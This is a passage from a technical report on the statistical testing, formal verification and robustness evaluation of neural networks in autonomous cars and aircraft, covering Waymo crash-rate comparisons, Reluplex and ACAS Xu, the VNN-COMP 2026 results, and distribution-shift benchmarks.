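A complete automated car is naturally compared with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

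More miles would be needed in practice, because even an excellent car will eventually be in a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injury rates take fewer miles to test because injuries are more common. About 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

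The human death rate has changed little since. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which corresponds to 214 to 272 million miles without a death.

### Adding what engineers knew before the tests

Developers usually have some evidence about a network's failure rate before statistical testing begins, from how they collected the data, trained the network and checked it. Bayesian inference can express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update the prior with the test results.

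A complete prior contains more detail than anyone knows. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that standard choices, such as treating all failure rates as equally likely, can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. They propose conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only part of the prior, such as an upper limit on the average failure rate or their confidence that the rate is below some value. The method then reports the worst result that any prior consistent with this information would give.

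Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a detector misses at most 1 sign in 10,000, and the requirement is 1 in 1,000. The worst prior places 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, since this is the unacceptable rate that tests are least likely to expose. After *n* successes, the odds that the detector meets its requirement are

9 × (0.9999 / 0.999)^*n*.

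After 830 successes, the engineers reach odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. If they had started with only 50% confidence, they would need 3,270 successes. If the requirement were itself 1 in 10,000, no number of successes would guarantee more than the original 90% confidence, because the worst prior could place the remaining 10% of the probability at a failure rate too close to the limit for the tests to distinguish the two.

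So a good deal depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues look to evidence from development, including formal verification of the network's robustness. Littlewood and Strigini doubted this kind of evidence for ordinary software. They calculated that if nothing was known about a development method beforehand, and it then succeeded in all of *n* projects, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But an earlier detector counts as a success here only if its miss rate was below 1 in 10,000, and establishing this by testing alone would have taken about 30,000 signs without a miss for each of the eight. The new detector would also have to resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

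### Combining robustness with the operational profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, draw more information from each labelled image by combining robustness with the operational profile. Robustness is a classifier's tendency to give the same answer to slightly altered versions of an input, and the operational profile is the probability of each kind of input occurring in real use.

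Their method divides the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same label. Engineers estimate from operational data how often real inputs fall into each cell. They then sample inputs within the cell and measure what share the network misclassifies. The failure rate is the sum

(probability of cell 1 × share misclassified in cell 1) + (probability of cell 2 × share misclassified in cell 2) + …

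In an illustrative case with three regions, clean signs make up 95% of inputs and the network misclassifies 0.01% of them. Wet signs make up 4.9%, with 0.1% misclassified, and muddy signs make up 0.1%, with 5% misclassified. The total probability of misclassification is about 0.0002, and muddy signs contribute about a quarter of it although they are one input in 1,000.

Many robustness checks establish only whether a region contains any misclassified input. Dong and colleagues want to know what proportion of inputs is misclassified, because practical applications tolerate some risk and almost no network classifies every possible input correctly. They tested their method on benchmark data, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

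The method assumes that inputs of different classes lie far enough apart for one label to cover a whole cell, which is similar to the separation assumption that made OOD detection learnable. The number of cells also grows very quickly with the number of features, and someone has to estimate the probability of each cell. An unfamiliar object lies in a cell with no operational data, so the cell's estimated probability may be close to zero only because nobody has recorded such an object yet.

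### Failures inside and outside the intended scope

All of these estimates concern inputs like those in the test sample. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, add a term for the rest. They divide inputs by whether they fall within the target application scope, which is another name for the ODD. If *f* is the failure rate within the scope and *q* is the share of inputs from outside it, then

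total failure rate ≤ *f* × (1 − *q*) + *q*.

The last term assumes that the component fails on every input outside the scope. Kläs and colleagues consider this assumption necessary because there are infinitely many such inputs, and nobody can test a representative sample of them.

Suppose a detector fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs within its scope, and 1 in 1,000 inputs falls outside that scope. If every out-of-scope input counts as a failure, the total failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.001, or about 0.0011, and out-of-scope inputs account for 91% of it. Testing ten times as much, with 300,000 successes instead of 30,000, could support an in-scope failure rate of 0.00001, but would only reduce the total to about 0.00101. Halving the share of out-of-scope inputs, without the extra testing, would reduce it to about 0.0006.

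The evidence is weaker for the larger term, *q*, because engineers usually cannot derive it from statistics alone and must rely partly on expert judgement, according to Kläs and colleagues. In their example, a detector has to find stop signs on public roads in Germany. Records of where the cars have driven help predict how often they will cross into France, and how quickly signs have changed in the past helps predict how soon the data will become outdated. Their estimate of *q* grows over time as signs, buildings and vehicles change, so a component could exceed its permitted failure rate without any change to the network.

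A monitor can reduce the second term if its maker can say how often it works. In the German example, half of the out-of-scope inputs come from cars abroad, and satellite positioning detects 99% of those, which removes 49.5% of the term. This would lower the total above from 0.0011 to about 0.0006. Detectors that learn what familiar inputs look like have an unknown miss rate, so Kläs and colleagues recommend using them as a last line of defence but leaving them out of the calculation.

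Assuming failure on every out-of-scope input is probably much too pessimistic in some cases. A French stop sign looks very much like a German one, and a network trained on German signs may well recognise it. A maker who expects the network to encounter French signs could collect some, test the network on them and include France in the scope. The assumption is harder to avoid for inputs that nobody expects.

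Labelling errors also make the in-scope term harder to test. For a target failure rate of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, Kläs and colleagues permit fewer than 149 misses in a perfectly labelled sample of 100,000 stop signs. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, they permit fewer than 64, because any wrong label could hide a miss. For a claimed failure rate of 0.0001, the same label error rate would be ten times the failure rate being tested.

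### A new city, a new season, a new network

The in-scope estimate is valid only while inputs follow the operational profile of the test sample. Suppose a detector passes 30,000 tests without a miss, which supports a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and 30 of the images show snow. Those 30 successes support only a claim that the detector misses fewer than about 10% of signs in snow. This uncertainty has little effect on the overall miss rate where snow appears in one image in 1,000. If the car moves to a city where snow appears in one image in ten, the test results are compatible with a miss rate of nearly 1%, almost a hundred times the original claim. The same problem arises in the original city if the maker collected the images over a whole year and then applies the average miss rate to January, when snow is more common.

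This is covariate shift, and a maker who knows the new mix of conditions can recalculate the average. But the recalculation needs enough tests in each condition, including those that used to be rare. Littlewood and Strigini similarly observed that the reliability of operating systems differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict reliability in a new environment from tests in an old one.

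After a network is retrained, its record of failure-free operation has to start again from zero unless developers can argue that the new network behaves like the old one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the program may then become. Developers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without failure. This problem is likely to be greater with networks, because retraining may alter every weight and with it the output for any input, whereas a programmer who corrects one line can often show that the rest of the program is unaffected.

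Zhao and colleagues' method also assumes independent trials, an unchanged network and a constant operational profile. They describe changes in the profile as a major challenge for every argument based on experience in use.

### Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Since 2016, driverless taxis have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, appears to be the newest peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash, and its human benchmark comes from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes.

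The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. An earlier peer-reviewed study by the same group covered 7.1 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), that study found that the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than for humans, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower.

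An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), published in July 2026, found a similar overall difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for humans. The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes. If chance in that count is the only uncertainty, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%.

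The largest of the other uncertainties is probably the definition of a crash. Companies must report even minor incidents involving automated cars, while human drivers never report about half of their crashes to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and judged that only 22% would have been reported to the police if a human had been driving. A looser or stricter judgement would have changed the result.

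The choice of human baseline also matters. The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted, and Streetsblog USA's report *waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) calls this standard far too low in its headline. Another possible baseline is drivers of newer cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that used both baselines to assess insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

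The IIHS results by city show how hard it is to apply such a record to another place. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect differences in which crashes count as reportable to the police. Still, nobody could have predicted the Austin result from the average for the other cities. Road type matters too. *Data*, an article on a Tucson news site, reports that in May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

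Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays the company's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes, over what Electrek reported as 271 million miles. That distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths, and at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes deaths on fast rural roads, so it is a poor baseline for city taxis.

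These records are good evidence that Waymo's fleet has had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in most of the places where it has driven, but much weaker evidence about any one network inside the cars. A car may avoid a crash because another sensor detected what the network missed, or because another driver braked. Many crashes also have nothing to do with perception. A regulator who wants to know how often the network fails on unfamiliar objects would need records of its outputs, checked against what was on the road.

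The records also come too late for the first approval, because the cars must drive tens of millions of miles on public roads to produce them. Test drives with a human ready to take over are safer, but engineers must then estimate what would have happened if the human had not intervened. Zhao and colleagues suggest a gradual release, in which the operator starts under tight restrictions and relaxes them as failure-free use accumulates. The first passengers and other road users would still bear an unmeasured risk. Littlewood and Strigini thought that society should openly decide whether to accept such a risk, and that technical evidence should not be overstated to justify it.

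## Formal verification of neural networks

A long run of successful tests can bound a network's failure rate, but it doesn't rule out failure on any particular untested input. Formal verification can rule it out by proving mathematically that the output has a stated property for every input in a defined set. The proof requires no assumption about how often each input occurs and no understanding of why the network behaves as it does. It therefore avoids both the OOD premise and the explainability premise, but only for that property and the inputs in that set.

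### A proof by intervals

Take a network with one input *x*, one hidden neuron *h* and one output *y*:

*h* = ReLU(2*x* − 1), *y* = 1 − 3*h*.

Engineers want to know whether *y* is positive whenever *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6. They can't test infinitely many inputs, but they can pass the whole range through the network at once. For these inputs, 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so *h* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2, and *y* = 1 − 3*h* lies between 0.4 and 1. The output is therefore positive throughout the range. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside this range, such as *x* = 0.9, where *h* is 0.8 and *y* is −1.4.

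In larger networks, simple intervals are often too wide. If two neurons both compute ReLU(*x*) and the output is their difference plus 0.15, the output is always 0.15. But with *x* from 0.4 to 0.6, intervals show only that the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which gives the output a lower bound of −0.05. Intervals therefore can't prove that the output is positive, even though it is, because they don't record that both neurons depend on the same *x*.

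One remedy is to split the range in half. On each half, the difference is between −0.1 and 0.1, so the output is at least 0.05. Another remedy is to write the bounds on each neuron as linear formulas in *x*, so that the two terms cancel. The best tools combine linear bounds with splitting, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual contest. These tools can also split on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases.

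### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its original design used a table of advice of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Developers found that 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes could replace the table. They had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considered such testing insufficient to rule out faults in a network.

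Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

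Reluplex proves a property of a neural network by showing that no input violates it. It represents the network as a set of linear equations plus one ReLU condition per neuron, then searches for an input that satisfies all of these while making the property false. To avoid trying every combination of on and off neurons, which could take 2^300 cases for 300 neurons, Reluplex lets a neuron break its ReLU condition temporarily, repairs it, and splits it into two cases only after five repairs. Often, only about 10% of the neurons had to be split.

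Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours for the proofs |
| In one type of encounter with an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
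| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. Another property, which said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow, failed in 35 networks. These failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore mean that the network is wrong or that the engineers specified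 the wrong property.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. Their proof turns logic puzzles, in which a set of clauses must all be true at once, into networks. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − ReLU(1 − *A* − *B* − *C*) equals 1 when at least one of *A*, *B* and *C* is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up *n* such expressions, and the sum reaches *n* only if every clause is true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do. Practical tools rely on trained networks usually being easier to verify than the worst case.

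The properties were easy to state because the five inputs were physical quantities. "Distant" is a lower limit on one number, and "directly ahead" is a range of angles. The original table also gave engineers an independent indication of the right answer. Because each property is stated over ranges of inputs, its proof covers every encounter within those ranges, including those absent from the training data. During flight, a simple check of the five numbers can confirm that an encounter is within the ranges.

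The proofs don't cover what the five numbers leave out, such as a second intruder or a faulty distance reading. They also don't show that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other, a question Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### Small changes to an image

For images, researchers most often prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if changing each of the input's values by up to a chosen amount *δ* never changes the label. Katz and colleagues tested this at five points for one ACAS Xu network. At one point, proving robustness took 6 seconds for *δ* = 0.01 but about four hours for *δ* = 0.1, because with a larger *δ* more neurons could be either on or off.

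Such a proof can cover an enormous number of images. If each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image may stay the same or move up or down by one shade, there are about 10^1466 variants, all of which look the same to a person. Tiny changes like these, sometimes chosen by an attacker, can flip a deep network's answer. The proof rules out this one known weakness, but it does not cover most of the changes that a car encounters.

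Fog might brighten a dark pixel by 100 shades. But raising *δ* to 100 doesn't work, because the set would contain much more than foggy versions of the image. If a stop sign and a speed limit sign differ by at most 200 shades at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within 100 shades of both. No classifier can give that image both labels, so no classifier can be robust at both signs.

Engineers could instead define fog by a formula, for example by mixing the clear image with a share *t* of uniform grey, where *t* ranges from 0 to 0.6. A verification tool can handle the resulting set of images, but the proof covers only fog that follows the formula, and real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A change of camera is even harder to model because it can alter colours, sharpness and distortion together. Experiments are needed to measure how accurate networks are in real fog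 or with blurred images.

Local robustness doesn't help with an unknown object, because it only establishes that the label stays the same when the image changes slightly. If a network mistakes an overturned lorry for a bridge, a proof of robustness would show that it makes the same mistake when every pixel is slightly brighter or darker. A new street photograph will also almost never match a verified image to within a few shades at every pixel, so the car can't check that a proof applies, whereas an aircraft can if its network takes only five numbers as input.

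Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. For 66.0%, it is both correct and provably robust to pixel changes of up to 2/255, or about two shades. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly and is provably robust on 35.5%. Like any test result, these percentages apply only to images from the same distribution as the test images.

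### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Engineers would like to prove that the network detects a pedestrian whenever there is one in the image. To state this property formally, they would need a condition on pixel values that is true of exactly the images that contain pedestrians. It would have to include children, people in wheelchairs and people half hidden behind a parked van, and exclude statues and posters. Such a condition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

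Local robustness avoids this problem because a person has already labelled the image at the centre of each set. One of the contest's problem sets applies the same approach to a simplified object detector, requiring that after any small change to the image, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object. This is closer to what a car needs, but someone still has to label every starting image, and each proof covers only small changes to that image.

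A specification is easier to write for a surrogate, a network that imitates an existing calculation. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) gives one such specification, that the output must stay between stated lower and upper limits for all inputs close to a given one. Another is monotonicity, meaning that raising a certain input never lowers the output. For example, the surrogate in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* might have to predict a longer braking distance for a heavier aircraft. For a network that detects pedestrians, no comparable rule relates the brightness of one pixel to the presence of a pedestrian.

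### What current tools can prove

The 2026 contest ran 13 tools on 3,618 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results depended heavily on the type of network and property:

| Problem set | Size of networks (parameters) | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, the ten original properties | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
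| VGG16 image classifier, small pixel changes | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, small pixel changes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers, changes of 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs, pixel changes of 1 to 15 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. In 2017, proving the first property alone took almost three hours per network on average. Three tools have since solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN finished some of them in under two seconds.

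The results for traffic signs are the most relevant to cars. Two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German test images correctly, yet no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. A network can therefore have high test accuracy without being robust to small changes. These networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, so other sign classifiers might do better.

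The National Academies concluded in 2025 that certification methods cover highly restrictive classes of change and do not scale to large, deep networks, so verification has to fall back on testing. The conclusion about restrictive classes still holds, since most of the image problems in the contest concern small changes to pixels. The conclusion about scale now needs some qualification, because α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for VGG16, a large network by the standards of this field. However, there were only 18 properties, and some of them let just one pixel change. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved, even though their designers had simplified the networks to make verification easier. These transformers also label only about 60%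 of images correctly.

The contest's problems are also selected, so its success rates don't show how often verification works in general. The designers of the transformer set removed images that a basic method could verify and images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe another set, whose designers first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for specially trained networks. The tool failed to finish 5% of them within 1,000 seconds. The designers then chose 60 problems, many of them hard, and the best tool in the contest solved 38.

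Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but those problems had no known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results. Its developers had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it in two months. Because a tool can report a false proof, a safety case that relies on a proof also needs evidence about the tool that produced it. The contest's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

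Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verification methods reason about exact numbers while the computer in a car or aircraft rounds after each calculation. Reluplex itself uses rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that it therefore could not guarantee correct results. Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a property with some margin, for instance that an output stays above 0.01 instead of above 0, if they can show that rounding errors are smaller than the margin.

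### ForMuLA and the approval of aircraft

Aviation authorities have taken an interest in these methods because structural coverage helps to expose unintended functions in ordinary software but not in neural networks. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study published in 2023 by EASA and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, examined whether formal methods could help. It concluded that they can be used to assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, for a set of key objectives in EASA's guidance, but that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

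Its test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from sensor readings. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not necessarily endanger a flight immediately. Collins Aerospace contributed a version of the problem to the contest, with three networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Some of the properties to be verified limit how much the estimate may change when between 2 and 16 inputs shift by 5% to 40%. Others require monotonicity, or an estimate within an expected range when the readings are within given ranges. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17, so the scaling problem no longer applies to networks of this size.

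In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a Collins Aerospace presentation, Cofer (2023) thinks aviation could first approve networks that have a small number of well-defined sensor inputs with known limits, which excludes images. These networks could perform even the most critical functions, but developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour through formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. He thinks complex networks can't yet meet these objectives.

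Cofer also reports on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Verification confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The method can therefore expose behaviour that nobody intended, but the engineers found this fault because they had thought to check oncoming aircraft. Proofs can rule out only unintended behaviours that someone has described in advance.

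### Camera movements, generated images and control loops

Researchers have tried to replace pixel changes with physically meaningful ones. One set of properties in the contest concerns a camera that moves slightly while pointed at an object indoors. The tools proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are only about 0.00001 metres (much less than the width of a human hair) or 0.00025 degrees. The designers calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, then allow all pixels to vary independently within those limits. For a larger movement, the limits would be so wide that the allowed images would include many that no camera could take.

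Another approach uses a second network that generates images from a few numbers. One problem set joins such a generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This lets engineers write a specification in metres and degrees, much as for ACAS Xu. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, 59 of them with proofs. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce. Tests would have to show whether a real camera produces the same images, and a generator trained on empty taxiways will probably never produce an image of spilled cargo.

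Verifying the whole control loop requires a property that holds over time. Engineers can look for a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Suppose a car's controller halves its deviation from the lane centre at each step, while wind and bumps add at most 0.4 metres. If the deviation is at most 1 metre now, it will be at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 metres after the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the car stays within 1 metre for the entire drive.

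The contest includes problems of this kind in which a network defines the safe set and the property must hold across the whole range of states. In one group, with two to six state variables, three tools solved all 12 problems and found half of the proposed safe sets faulty. In another group, two tools proved 68 of 80 stability properties for a simulated quadcopter and refuted the rest.

All of these proofs rely on a model of how the vehicle moves. In the quadcopter problems, the model is a small network trained to approximate the true dynamics. In the lane example, a gust that the model doesn't account for could add 0.6 metres and push the car to 1.1 metres, outside the safe set, even though the proof is correct. These problems also give the controller the vehicle's state directly, whereas a car has to estimate its position from camera images. To extend the proof to the complete car, engineers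 would need a guaranteed limit on the error of that estimate, including for scenes unlike any in the training data.

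## Experiments on accuracy when conditions change

Researchers can measure how a vision network behaves in real fog or with a different camera, although nobody can yet prove how it will behave. They train a network under one set of conditions, test it under another and compare the scores. In the best-known experiments, from 2019 to 2021, some researchers artificially altered ordinary test images, some collected images from new places and times, and others retrained the same network many times to see whether the copies would behave alike.

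### Artificial fog, noise and blur

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, frost, fog, low contrast and pixelation. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, is meant to test networks on corruptions they were not trained on, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers who use it from training on the same ones.

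ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, mislabelled 23.9% of the clean images, about 54% of the foggy ones, and about 61% on average over all 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich report errors on corrupted images relative to those of an older network, AlexNet, so the last two figures have been converted back into ordinary percentages.

AlexNet's error rate on clean images was 43.5%, and the newer ResNet-50's was 23.9%. Corruption added about 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and about 37 to ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 therefore made fewer errors on corrupted images only because it made fewer errors on clean ones.

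Simple repairs had mixed results. In earlier experiments, training a network on one type of blur hadn't prepared it for other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from images before classification, but overall performance got worse, probably because the filter also erased fine detail from images that had no noise. As networks got larger, errors fell faster on corrupted images than on clean ones.

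An average over corruptions also depends on which ones the designers included. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping if networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. ImageNet-C has three types of noise and only one of fog, so a technique that helps only with noise could improve three of the 15 scores, even though a car maker may care much more about fog.

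### New hospitals, places and years

Resistance to artificial corruption need not carry over to real changes. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, mention a training method that improved robustness on a standard set of images but consistently reduced it on satellite images. They assembled ten datasets in which the change comes from real differences between hospitals, cameras, regions or years. Four of them use images from medicine, wildlife monitoring, farming and satellites:

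| Task | New condition | Familiar score | Score under the new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tumours in tissue images | A hospital absent from the training data | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find heads of wheat in photographs of fields | Another continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use in satellite images, worst region | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 |

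The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the animals, where the score combines missed and false identifications and gives each species equal weight.

A network may score lower in a new place because the task is harder there, rather than because the place is unfamiliar. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the heads harder for any network to pick out. Where possible, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second network on data that included the new place and tested both networks there. The 13.7-point gap for wheat comes from such a comparison.

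The tumour comparison used scores from different hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point gap might arise because the new hospital's images are harder to classify. But Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that some networks reached about 95% accuracy at the new hospital, which suggests that its images are not much harder. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue.

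Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods intended to make networks less sensitive to such changes. At the new hospital, these methods gave average accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. They clearly helped on only one of the ten datasets, which concerns toxic online comments.

These results show how large a drop in accuracy can be, but not how often drops occur, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped. They left out a driving dataset, BDD100K, after finding no substantial drop across changes in weather, time and location. The networks only had to identify which kinds of object appeared in an image. Other researchers had found drops on the same dataset when networks had to locate or outline objects, which is closer to what driving requires.

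Changes can also have a greater effect in combination than alone. In the satellite data, the difference in accuracy between regions appeared only when the network was tested on later years. A maker who tested new regions and new years separately could miss this difference.

### Networks that the usual test can't tell apart

Suppose every stop sign in the training images is both red and eight-sided, and no other object is either. One network learns to rely on the colour and another on the shape. The test images come from the same distribution, so both networks score 100%. On a road where the signs have faded to grey, the first network misses all of them and the second misses none. More test images from the original distribution would not reveal the difference. The maker might get either network, depending on the random seed, a number that sets things like the initial weights and the order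 of the training examples.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on the usual test. This matters for safety when those networks behave differently in new conditions.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tested whether networks that score alike on ordinary images also score alike when conditions change. It reports training ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images (standard deviation 0.11 percentage points) and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones (standard deviation 2.4 points). If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst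 networks on pixelated images would be about 11 points apart, although all 50 scored almost identically on ordinary images.

A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted ones, and its accuracy on one type of corruption was a poor guide to its accuracy on another. If a manufacturer trained 50 networks and kept the one most accurate on pixelated images, it would have little reason to expect that network to be the most accurate on low-contrast images.

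D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a network designed to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the usual test, although only 287 images came from that camera. Two versions estimated the probability of disease with similar reliability for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera.

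Koh and colleagues saw less of this variation. Across their datasets, except two that measure small subgroups, the standard deviation between training runs averaged 2.0 points in familiar conditions and 2.6 in new ones. They suggest that their networks varied less because the training data came from several places and they used data from yet another place to choose between networks. In the stop-sign example, a few faded signs in the training data would likewise have penalised the network that relied on colour.

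Underspecification is another reason to restart a network's safety record after retraining. Even with the same code and data, a new random seed can produce a network that passes the old tests but fails in different conditions. Test results are therefore evidence about one set of weights, and weaker evidence about the training procedure that produced them.

### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not in real use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous.

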